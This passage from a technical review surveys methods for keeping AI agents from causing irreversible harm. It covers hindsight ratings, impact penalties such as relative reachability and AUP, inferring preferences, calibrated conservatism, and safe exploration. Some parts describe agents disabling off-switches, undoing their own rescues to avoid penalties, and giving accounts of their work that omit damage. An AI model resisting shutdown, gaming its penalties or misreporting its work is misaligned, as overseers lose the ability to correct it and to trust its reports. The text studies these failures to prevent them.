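1. Show the state after the clip. Put a short list of what has changed next to the recording, including changes that are not visible on the screen. Take it from the system's own records, because an agent's account of its work may leave out the damage. Li and colleagues gave their raters a description of the computer's state with every scenario. Their instructions to the reward model explain that a plan to restore a backup is less effective if no backup exists.
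2. State what nobody can undo, and for how long the rest will last. "All customer records are gone and there is no copy" gives the rater more to go on than "database error". The reversibility classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose for tool calls could supply a standard wording.
3. Ask raters to write down what the agent did before they choose. Li and colleagues did this when 30 people compared videos of agents repairing damage. They also told raters to ignore failed attempts, an instruction to leave out here, since an agent that tried and failed to delete a backup may succeed next time.
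4. Match the question to the learner. Ask about immediate outcomes if the learner will infer rewards and plan for itself. If the agent will maximise the rater's score directly, ask which clip the rater would rather have happen, given everything that follows from it.
5. Include comparisons with stated chances of ruin, which can reveal how large a loss is.
6. Wait for outcomes that arrive soon and simulate those that do not.
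7. Have two people rate some of the pairs, and report how many raters accept permanent losses instead of silently removing them.

The fifth step is meant to measure how large a loss is. Ordinary comparisons can't do this when raters nearly always reject the shortcut, as in the 1% gamble, because their choices show only that the loss is large. Suppose the rater chooses between a careful step that earns 1 and a job that earns 5 but has a stated chance p of wiping everything. With a forecast of V for Intact and 0 for Ruined, the careful step scores 1 + V and the job scores 5 + (1 − p)V. The rater is equally likely to choose either when p = 4/V.

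The table gives the probability that a rater accepts the job under the logistic formula.

| Forecast for Intact | 8% chance of ruin | 1% chance of ruin | 0.4% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 98% |
| 400 | almost 0 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 50% |

A few dozen answers about the 1% chance would distinguish a forecast of 50 from one of 1,000. A rater who refuses the job however small the chance may be weighing an unlimited future.

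These questions should describe the gamble in words, because a recording shows only one result, and a rater who sees the data survive may reward luck. However, Kahneman and Tversky's work on gambles found that people tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight, so a forecast inferred from very small chances may be too high. It is worth checking whether answers at 8%, 1% and 0.4% imply the same value.

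For the sixth step, a developer must decide how much of the future to show. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from stopping after N steps of hindsight when comparing two policies:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With rewards from 0 to 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound falls below 1 only after about 620 steps. The bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so no simulation of fixed length is guaranteed to capture the full size of a permanent loss.

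Getting the order right can take much less. If the simulation runs each of the two ten-step clips for ten more steps, the careful clip leads 20 to 14, and even a rater who counts only what they see picks it 99.8% of the time.

The learner must then fit that choice to all twenty steps. If it assumes partial return and fits the choice to only the first ten, it treats the consequences as rewards earned inside the clip, which is the same mistake that makes an agent hoard its budget.

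### Comparing only clips that end in the same state

Pairs of clips with the same ending sped up reward learning in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations. But using only such pairs would miss lasting harm, because that harm is part of the forecasts that cancel when the endings match.

In the backup example, one clip could show a careful step followed by the shortcut, and the other could show the shortcut followed by a step in Ruined. Both start in Intact and end in Ruined. The first earns 6 and the second 5, so the rater picks the first 73% of the time, and the learner can infer that a careful step earns 1 more than a step in Ruined. Comparing the shortcut alone with a step in Ruined lets it infer that the shortcut earns 5 more. These comparisons give the learner all the rewards relative to a step in Ruined, but not how much better it is to end in Intact. Forecasts of 0, 100 and −100 for Intact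 fit the rater's choices equally well.

Whether this matters depends on how the agent uses the result. A planner whose model includes Ruined as a permanent state with zero reward can calculate the loss from the rewards, and it avoids the shortcut unless it discounts the future steeply. An agent that just picks the action with the highest learned reward wipes the data, because that action has a reward of 5 and the alternative has a reward of 1.

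A sensible compromise is to estimate rewards from pairs of clips with the same ending, and forecasts from a separate set of pairs with different endings. The second set should include the questions with stated chances. An auditor can check the balance by counting the pairs in which only one clip ends in a state the agent can never leave. If there are none, the raters have never had to choose between keeping something and losing it for good.

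### Where hindsight runs out

The accuracy of a simulated outcome depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues repeated one training experiment with a much smaller language model as the simulator. The shoppers' average score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do limited harm because a chatbot cannot change the simulated outcome by misleading the user.

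Showing raters simulated outcomes removes the incentive to mislead them about the future, but training can still favour any action whose harm the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator learned from training runs in which a program restored the database after every data loss. It will show the data coming back, and raters will approve the action that lost it with more confidence than if they had seen no outcome. Developers should first test the simulator on irreversible actions whose results are already known.

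Waiting for real outcomes avoids this problem, but rare losses seldom appear in the data. If an action wipes a database one time in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand delayed ratings will include no loss. The raters would then have good reason to be satisfied, and the agent would learn from their ratings that the action is safe.

After a catastrophe, even the first delayed rating comes too late, and there may be nobody left to give it. People can judge such an event only in advance, from a description or a simulation, so they must again predict its effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible, in which case an agent can only limit the consequences. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the agent needs a safeguard that works before anyone has rated the result, such as a penalty on the action itself or a person who can step in and act in the agent's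 place.

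## Adding a penalty for lasting side effects

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much an action changes what the agent can still reach or achieve. The penalty depends on how the environment works rather than on ratings, so it can discourage an agent from wiping a database even if no rater has seen that happen. The designer also doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone. But somebody still has to decide what to compare the agent's effects with, how to measure them and how much weight to give them.

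### Why keeping options open has value

Economists developed an argument for this kind of caution in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody is sure what it is worth undeveloped. Suppose development is worth 5, whether it happens now or next year. Leaving the land alone is worth either 0 or 8, with equal odds, and we will learn which next year.

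Someone who has to decide now compares 5 from developing the land with an average of 4 from leaving it alone, and develops it. Someone who can wait will develop it if leaving it alone turns out to be worth 0, and leave it alone if that turns out to be worth 8, for an average of (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. Waiting therefore adds 1.5, even for a person who doesn't mind risk. This gain is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information from delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974).

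If delay reduces the payoff by 1, the information is still worth 1.5, but waiting is only 0.5 better than acting at once. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value corresponds to the 1.5, while the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use to study investment corresponds to the 0.5. If delay reduces the payoff by more than 1.5, acting at once is better, even though the action is irreversible.

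*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designer corrects the mistakes. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that the world is already fairly well arranged for people, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

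An agent that is unsure of its future goals may not become cautious without a penalty. Mayer (2024) tested this in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, an MIT thesis, using small games with two or four locations. A robot helps a person whose goal moves around, and the robot's irreversible actions permanently remove routes. The robot rarely took irreversible actions when the person acted optimally, but when the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, it took more of them the more often the goal moved.

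A possible explanation is that information about a changing goal soon goes out of date. In the land example, if next year's answer gave no information about later years, waiting would be worth 5, the same as acting now. The games are tiny, but they are a reason not to rely on changing goals alone to make an agent careful.

### What to compare the agent's effects with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

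$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and λ is the weight. Unlike a ban on irreversible actions, a penalty lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough. The same penalty can make the agent walk around a vase instead of knocking it over when the detour is short.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Main problem |
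|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Penalises changes the agent did not cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | Can reward the agent for undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Gives no reason to prevent delayed damage from an earlier action |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with the starting state baseline using the example of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes it off the belt. Both inaction baselines avoid this interference, because the customer would have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

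In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes the agent only once, when the agent rescues the vase, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

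The stepwise baseline needs a forecast to catch delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. Designers therefore simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing and one in which it does nothing from the start.

Without such a simulation, the penalty for disabling an off-switch can be far too small. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. On the first step, doing nothing is almost as good for this goal as disabling the switch, because the agent could still disable it on the second. At a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

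Even with a simulation, the stepwise baseline can remove useful incentives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation has the agent do nothing after opening the door, so the baseline penalizes it for the broken vase immediately. The total penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so the penalty gives it no incentive to do so.

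For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues went back to comparing with inaction from the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, they proposed continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task remains complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, that the continuing reward may outweigh later side effects, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal diagram to find the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the vase being safe, and prohibiting only actions that undo them. This requires a clear goal and a correct diagram, so they consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

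### How to measure the change

A simple measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r reduces the score of slow routes. If γ_r is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

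Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a small world where a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box to the side is irreversible in a strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, but pushing it into a corner makes many more states unreachable. The agent pushed the box into the corner when trained with the unreachability penalty, with every baseline they used, but took the slightly longer and safer path with relative reachability.

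Turner and colleagues measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i is the total discounted reward the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Even randomly generated rewards worked in the paper's tests, and five were enough. The proposed explanation is that actions such as breaking equipment interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer failed to specify.

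They compared several agents in five small worlds. The table shows whether each agent avoided the unwanted behaviour.

| Agent | Crate pushed into corner | Collision with a person | Off-switch disabled | Rescue undone | Delivery blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
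| AUP, penalty for gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects only. This avoids discouraging improvements, but an auditor should check whether such an agent avoids being switched off.

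In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty weight by how well the agent then scored on a measure of true performance that was hidden from it. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. The results show that a suitable weight existed in these worlds, but not how to find one without that measure.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive the measure from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state. The agent earns a bonus for being able to do these tasks, but only up to the level it would have had by doing nothing. In an environment without chance events, the bonus is

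$$\lambda\, D \sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(V_i(s_t),V_i(s'_t)\big)$$

F(i) is the probability of task i, and V_i is the discounted value of being able to complete it. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Without the cap, the agent takes the sushi so that it can still complete any future task that involves the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the cap removes this incentive when nothing happens by chance.

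Another test of the method used puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck against walls. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent whose only bonus is for being able to return to the start loses that bonus once it collects a coin, whether or not it gets a box stuck. In the two-box puzzle, this agent caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no safeguard. An agent with an exactly computed future-task bonus caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and a neural network that approximated it averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with three for an agent with no safeguard.

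For the exact method, they used the largest penalty weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward. A designer can apply this rule without knowing the true preferences. But the rule sets no upper limit on the weight when the safe way of doing a task carries no penalty, and it can give too small a weight when the task itself requires large changes.

### Tests in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through a grid and earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The task reward ignores the green cells, which the agent can easily destroy. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have developed without the agent.

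*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced the many random goals of AUP with one. A neural network, trained on screens from an agent moving at random, summarised each screen as a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
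|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The result on the last task is the most encouraging, because that task includes changes the agent does not cause. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting grid usually left the agent with no reward on that task. In two of the three tasks without random growth, however, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward.

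Turner and colleagues could not explain why a single auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. They also tested the agents in the environments used for training, so the scores don't show how well the agents would avoid side effects in new ones. And because the agent must learn to avoid the penalty, it can still make serious mistakes during training.

A short proof in the paper shows why AUP is lenient about reversible changes. If the agent can certainly get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, their values differ by at most

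$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this difference is 9.6 for a change that takes ten steps to reverse and can be as large as 100 for a permanent change.

### Inferring what to leave alone

All these penalties treat the loss of an option as bad, whether or not anyone wants that option. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already shaped the places where robots work. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, people must have walked around it, so they probably want it intact.

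The algorithm considers what people might have done before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function, it computes how likely people pursuing that reward would be to leave the world in its present state, adding up the probabilities of all the possible histories. It then picks the reward function that makes the present state most likely and adds it to the reward the designer specified.

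Inferring preferences from the state in which a robot finds its environment can distinguish welcome irreversible effects from unwanted ones. In one test, a toy train runs on batteries that nobody replaces. The robot finds the train running and one of the two original batteries gone, and infers that using batteries is acceptable. It then puts the last battery in the train, even when its task reward doesn't mention the train. Relative reachability penalises using the last battery, so an agent with that penalty lets the train stop.

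The method failed when a vase stood far from the route a person had taken. A sensible person would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. This happened when the robot knew where the person had started. If the robot allows for many possible starting points, it also considers histories in which the person could have broken the vase.

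The same limit applies to an old backup. Its survival gives an agent some evidence that people value it if many who needed disk space have left it in place, but the evidence is weak if nobody else had permission to delete it.

Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and assumed that the robot knew how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models for both and reproduced movement skills of simulated robots from a single observed state. This shows that the inference can scale beyond small grids, although copying a movement is a different problem from working out what not to destroy.

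### The price of ruin in the backup example

The backup example has no "do nothing" action, so we use the careful step as the baseline. We scale the penalty so that certain ruin counts as 1. An agent that looks only at its next reward compares 1 for a careful step with 5 − λ for the shortcut, so any weight λ above 4 makes it choose the careful step.

If an action earns 5 but has a probability p of causing ruin, the agent compares 1 with 5 − λp, so the weight λ must exceed 4/p to deter it. For the 1% gamble, that means a weight above 400. A rater refuses the same gamble when their forecast for Intact is above 400. Choosing a weight therefore means deciding how much the data are worth, which one-sided comparisons don't reveal.

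The effect of a given weight also depends on the measure it multiplies. The agent can reach both states from Intact but only one from Ruined, so relative reachability without discounting gives the shortcut a penalty of 1/2. For AUP, suppose each auxiliary reward gives both states a random value between 0 and 1. While the data are intact, the agent can choose the state with the higher reward, so it averages 2/3 per step. After the data are ruined, it averages 1/2. This loss of 1/6 is a quarter of the original average, so the penalty is about 1/4 when the discount factor is close to 1.

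| Measure | Penalty for certain ruin | Weight that deters the shortcut | Weight that deters a 1% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to the worst case | 1 | Above 4 | Above 400 |
| Relative reachability | 1/2 | Above 8 | Above 800 |
| AUP with random goals | 1/4 | Above 16 | Above 1,600 |

A designer who copies a weight from a paper that uses a different measure could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

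The weight needed also depends on the baseline. Raters who have accepted ruin as normal can teach an agent that a careful step earns 0, the shortcut 4 and a step in Ruined 0. Suppose the agent plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and certain ruin again counts as 1. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies once, so the weight λ must exceed 4 to deter the shortcut. Under the inaction baseline, it applies at every step after the loss, for a discounted total of 100λ, so any weight above 0.04 is enough. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, a one-time penalty has no effect, however large.

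The penalty can also stop an agent from spending a budget it should spend. In the earlier budget example, waiting earned −1 and the purchase earned 20. If spending the money also counts as a change of 1, an agent that looks only at its next reward compares −1 with 20 − λ and keeps the money at any weight λ above 21. The weight needed to prevent the 1% gamble with the data is far higher. One weight can prevent the gamble and still allow the purchase only if the measure counts losing the data as at least 19 times as serious as spending the money.

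### When inaction is dangerous or change is welcome

Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions. The designer penalises the mass of waste, which favours reactions that release a little toxic waste over those that release a lot of harmless oxygen. Increasing the penalty's weight eventually makes the system shut the plant down, but never makes it choose the harmless waste. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

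AUP lets the designer choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean air, but the designer then has to specify those values correctly, which is the task the penalty was supposed to make easier. Shah and colleagues' method gets some information about these values from the state of the world. It can't help with a harm nobody has had a chance to avoid, such as waste from a new reaction.

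All the inaction baselines require someone to define what doing nothing means. This is easy for a cleaning robot, but a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by doing nothing.

Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should be what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent is not to blame for harm it didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. Their view better suits an agent that already runs something. If a database agent stops halfway through moving records between servers, it is responsible for the resulting mess. A better baseline would be to finish or reverse the current transfer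 and then stop, but someone who knows the system has to write that rule.

Another difficulty is that small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. Moving around a room may eventually change the weather somewhere. If the agent can predict such effects, every action looks like a large change from the baseline, and the agent stops acting. Better prediction therefore makes the problem worse. Lowering the penalty's weight lets the agent act again, but then the penalty may be too small to prevent real harm. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 that designers compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, so that changes that could just as easily have had other causes cancel out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

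### Tuning the weight to a rate of harm

A common way to choose the weight is to start high and reduce it until the agent does something useful. In AUP's small worlds, an agent with a weight λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, which left a negative reward of 1 − λ. In SafeLife, agents with large weights stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

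Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each step, the program updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

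Here ℓ_t is the harm observed at that step (from 0 to 1), α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a fully harmful step raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel one harmful step.

The rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Overman and Bayati prove that if the starting weight λ₀ is not too high, the average harm over the first n steps, H_n, satisfies

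$$H_n \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}\Big)$$

where λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. The last term shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average is at most α. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical choices. In one game, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% led to actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty. For frequent and limited harms, setting a target largely removes the need to guess the penalty's weight.

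The guarantee does not prevent permanent harm. Suppose the weight in the backup example starts at 4.1, with certain ruin counted as 1 and the same settings for α and η. The agent takes 21 careful steps, each of which lowers the weight by 0.005, until it reaches 3.995. The agent then takes the shortcut and destroys the data, and only afterward does the program raise the weight to 4.09. If only the moment of destruction counts as harm, the average over the first thousand steps is 0.1%, far below the 5% target, so the guarantee still holds even though all the data are lost.

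The method still fails if every later step without the data counts as harmful, because the average harm then approaches 100% and no weight can bring it down. The proof excludes this case by requiring what Lekeufack and colleagues call an "eventually safe" family of decisions. This means that, whatever the situation, the average harm over K steps must be low if the agent keeps to some level of caution for those steps. They say this isn't guaranteed in general. Overman and Bayati obtain it by assuming that the baseline action causes no harm in any state, which would have to include Ruined.

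This applies the wash-out assumption to harm, so the rate of harm must be able to return to an acceptable level after anything the agent has done. A designer who chose a penalty because raters' judgments of permanent loss were unreliable would still be relying on this assumption when setting the penalty's weight.

The way harm is measured can also hide lasting harm. In the MACHIAVELLI tests, Overman and Bayati count only violations beyond those in the least harmful action still available. This is reasonable when the game offers no good choice, but once an agent has destroyed all its good options, the measure counts no further harm.

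Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large penalty should prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, instead of being weighed against its reward. In the backup example, an agent that asked whenever the expected penalty exceeded 0.005 would stop to ask before both the shortcut and the 1% gamble, and nobody would have to decide in advance how much the data is worth. It would also stop to ask before spending the budget, but somebody could then tell it to go ahead.

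## Exploring and asking for help where mistakes are permanent

Most theories of exploration assume that an agent can recover from whatever it tries. When an action can't be undone, such as wiping a database, the agent needs either some knowledge of its surroundings or somebody to ask. Without either, it can learn that the action is a mistake only by taking it.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has T steps and two buttons. One button leads to Heaven, where every step earns 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every step earns 0. The agent cannot leave either place. In a second possible world the buttons are swapped, and the agent has no information about which world it is in.

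Suppose the first press already earns the reward of the place it leads to, and the agent presses the left button with probability p. If the left button leads to Heaven, the agent's expected loss is (1 − p)T. If it leads to Hell, the expected loss is pT. These add up to T for any p, so the expected loss is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. In Plaut and colleagues' version, the first press earns the same in both worlds, so the bound is (T − 1)/2.

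Waiting doesn't help either. Suppose the database agent finds a new command. In one world the command is an upgrade, and every later step earns 2. In the other it wipes the data and the backup, and every later step earns 0. Until it runs the command, the agent can take careful steps that earn 1 each. If it runs the command after k careful steps, it loses k in the first world compared with upgrading at once, and T − k in the second compared with never running the command. The sum is again T. Careful steps give no information about the command, so no schedule for trying it can keep the loss small in both worlds.

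An agent's shortfall is the total reward it loses over its whole run, compared with some benchmark. Learning theorists call this regret, but it is different from the regret of a clip. They usually want the shortfall to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Here, in at least one of the worlds, the average loss per step never falls below one half.

### Why trying everything is fatal

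A weaker goal is for the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its present situation. In the backup example, an agent that has wiped the database meets this standard because all actions in Ruined are equally good.

Even this modest aim is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the highest possible reward forever. They then prove that any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second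 outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its ability to act.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the next try brings the highest reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments.
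3. In the second environment, an agent that never tries again falls short of the best achievable reward forever. But it is supposed to become optimal in every computable environment. It must therefore try everything infinitely often.
4. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving m tries is at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

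A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds and maximises the reward it expects, can escape this problem by giving up exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action earns 1/2, and another earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come. At first, the second action is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes more than 99% sure that the date will never come, and it stops trying.

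Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent may never find something better. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

### What standard guarantees assume

Published guarantees for exploring agents avoid "Heaven or Hell" by adding an assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into types, and an auditor can check a paper for each one. The right-hand column applies them to the backup example.

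| Assumption | What it means for the database |
|---|---|
| A program resets the environment after each episode | The shortcut costs at most the rest of one episode |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Somebody has added a way to restore the data |
| Shortfall counts only from the agent's present state | The shortcut costs nothing once the agent is in Ruined |
| The agent knows beforehand which actions are catastrophic | It never takes the shortcut, and has nothing to learn about it |
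| The agent can ask for help | A mentor shows it what to do instead |

The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. A paper may compare the agent with an ideal policy only on the states that the agent visited, without accounting for better states that the ideal policy would have reached. Under this comparison, an agent that enters Hell on its first step scores almost perfectly.

Simple decision problems, in which an action has no effect on later choices, can hide the same assumption. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that theorists usually limit how bad a single reward can be, so the agent can try every action at least once and lose only a limited amount.

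### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent that already knows something about its environment can avoid some risks while exploring. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts with a probability distribution over how the environment might work. It requires that an agent recalled at a random moment be able to return home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%. Among the plans that meet this requirement, the agent picks the one it expects to learn the most from.

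The return plan must rely only on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent can go down a slope and knows there is a way back, either to the left or straight up, but doesn't know which. No single plan works in both cases, so the slope counts as unsafe under the rule.

Averages are also misleading. If a road home is either always open or always blocked, with equal odds, the averages describe a road that is open half the time. An agent that plans with them expects to get through after a few tries, although in half the cases it never will. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026) finds a similar weakness in recent planners and proves that a planner which uses only the average future cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. Such a planner may be unable to distinguish a 1% chance of losing every record from the certain loss of 1% of them.

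Deciding whether any plan satisfies Moldovan and Abbeel's rule is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated chance of getting home. The agent may therefore reject some safe plans, but if its initial beliefs are right, it never accepts one that breaks the rule.

They tested this on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but not climb them. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps.

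| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The rover without a safety rule learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rule based on averages did just as badly, even when set to 98%. But the safe rover had a head start, because its initial beliefs came from satellite measurements of the same terrain.

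Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use measurements from nearby states to infer which states are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold. The agent may visit a state only if the state's safety value is almost certainly high enough and the agent can both reach it from states already known to be safe and return to them through safe states.

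The method relies on a limit to how fast safety changes from place to place. If a state's safety value is 0.5 above the threshold and changes by at most 0.1 per metre, everything within five metres is safe. The agent extends the safe area by measuring the most uncertain states at its edge. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

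The theorem requires a starting area known to be safe, actions with known and certain results, and a correct limit on how fast safety changes. In the Mars test, the rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that ignored the return journey got stuck, and one that ignored steepness attempted an unsafe slope.

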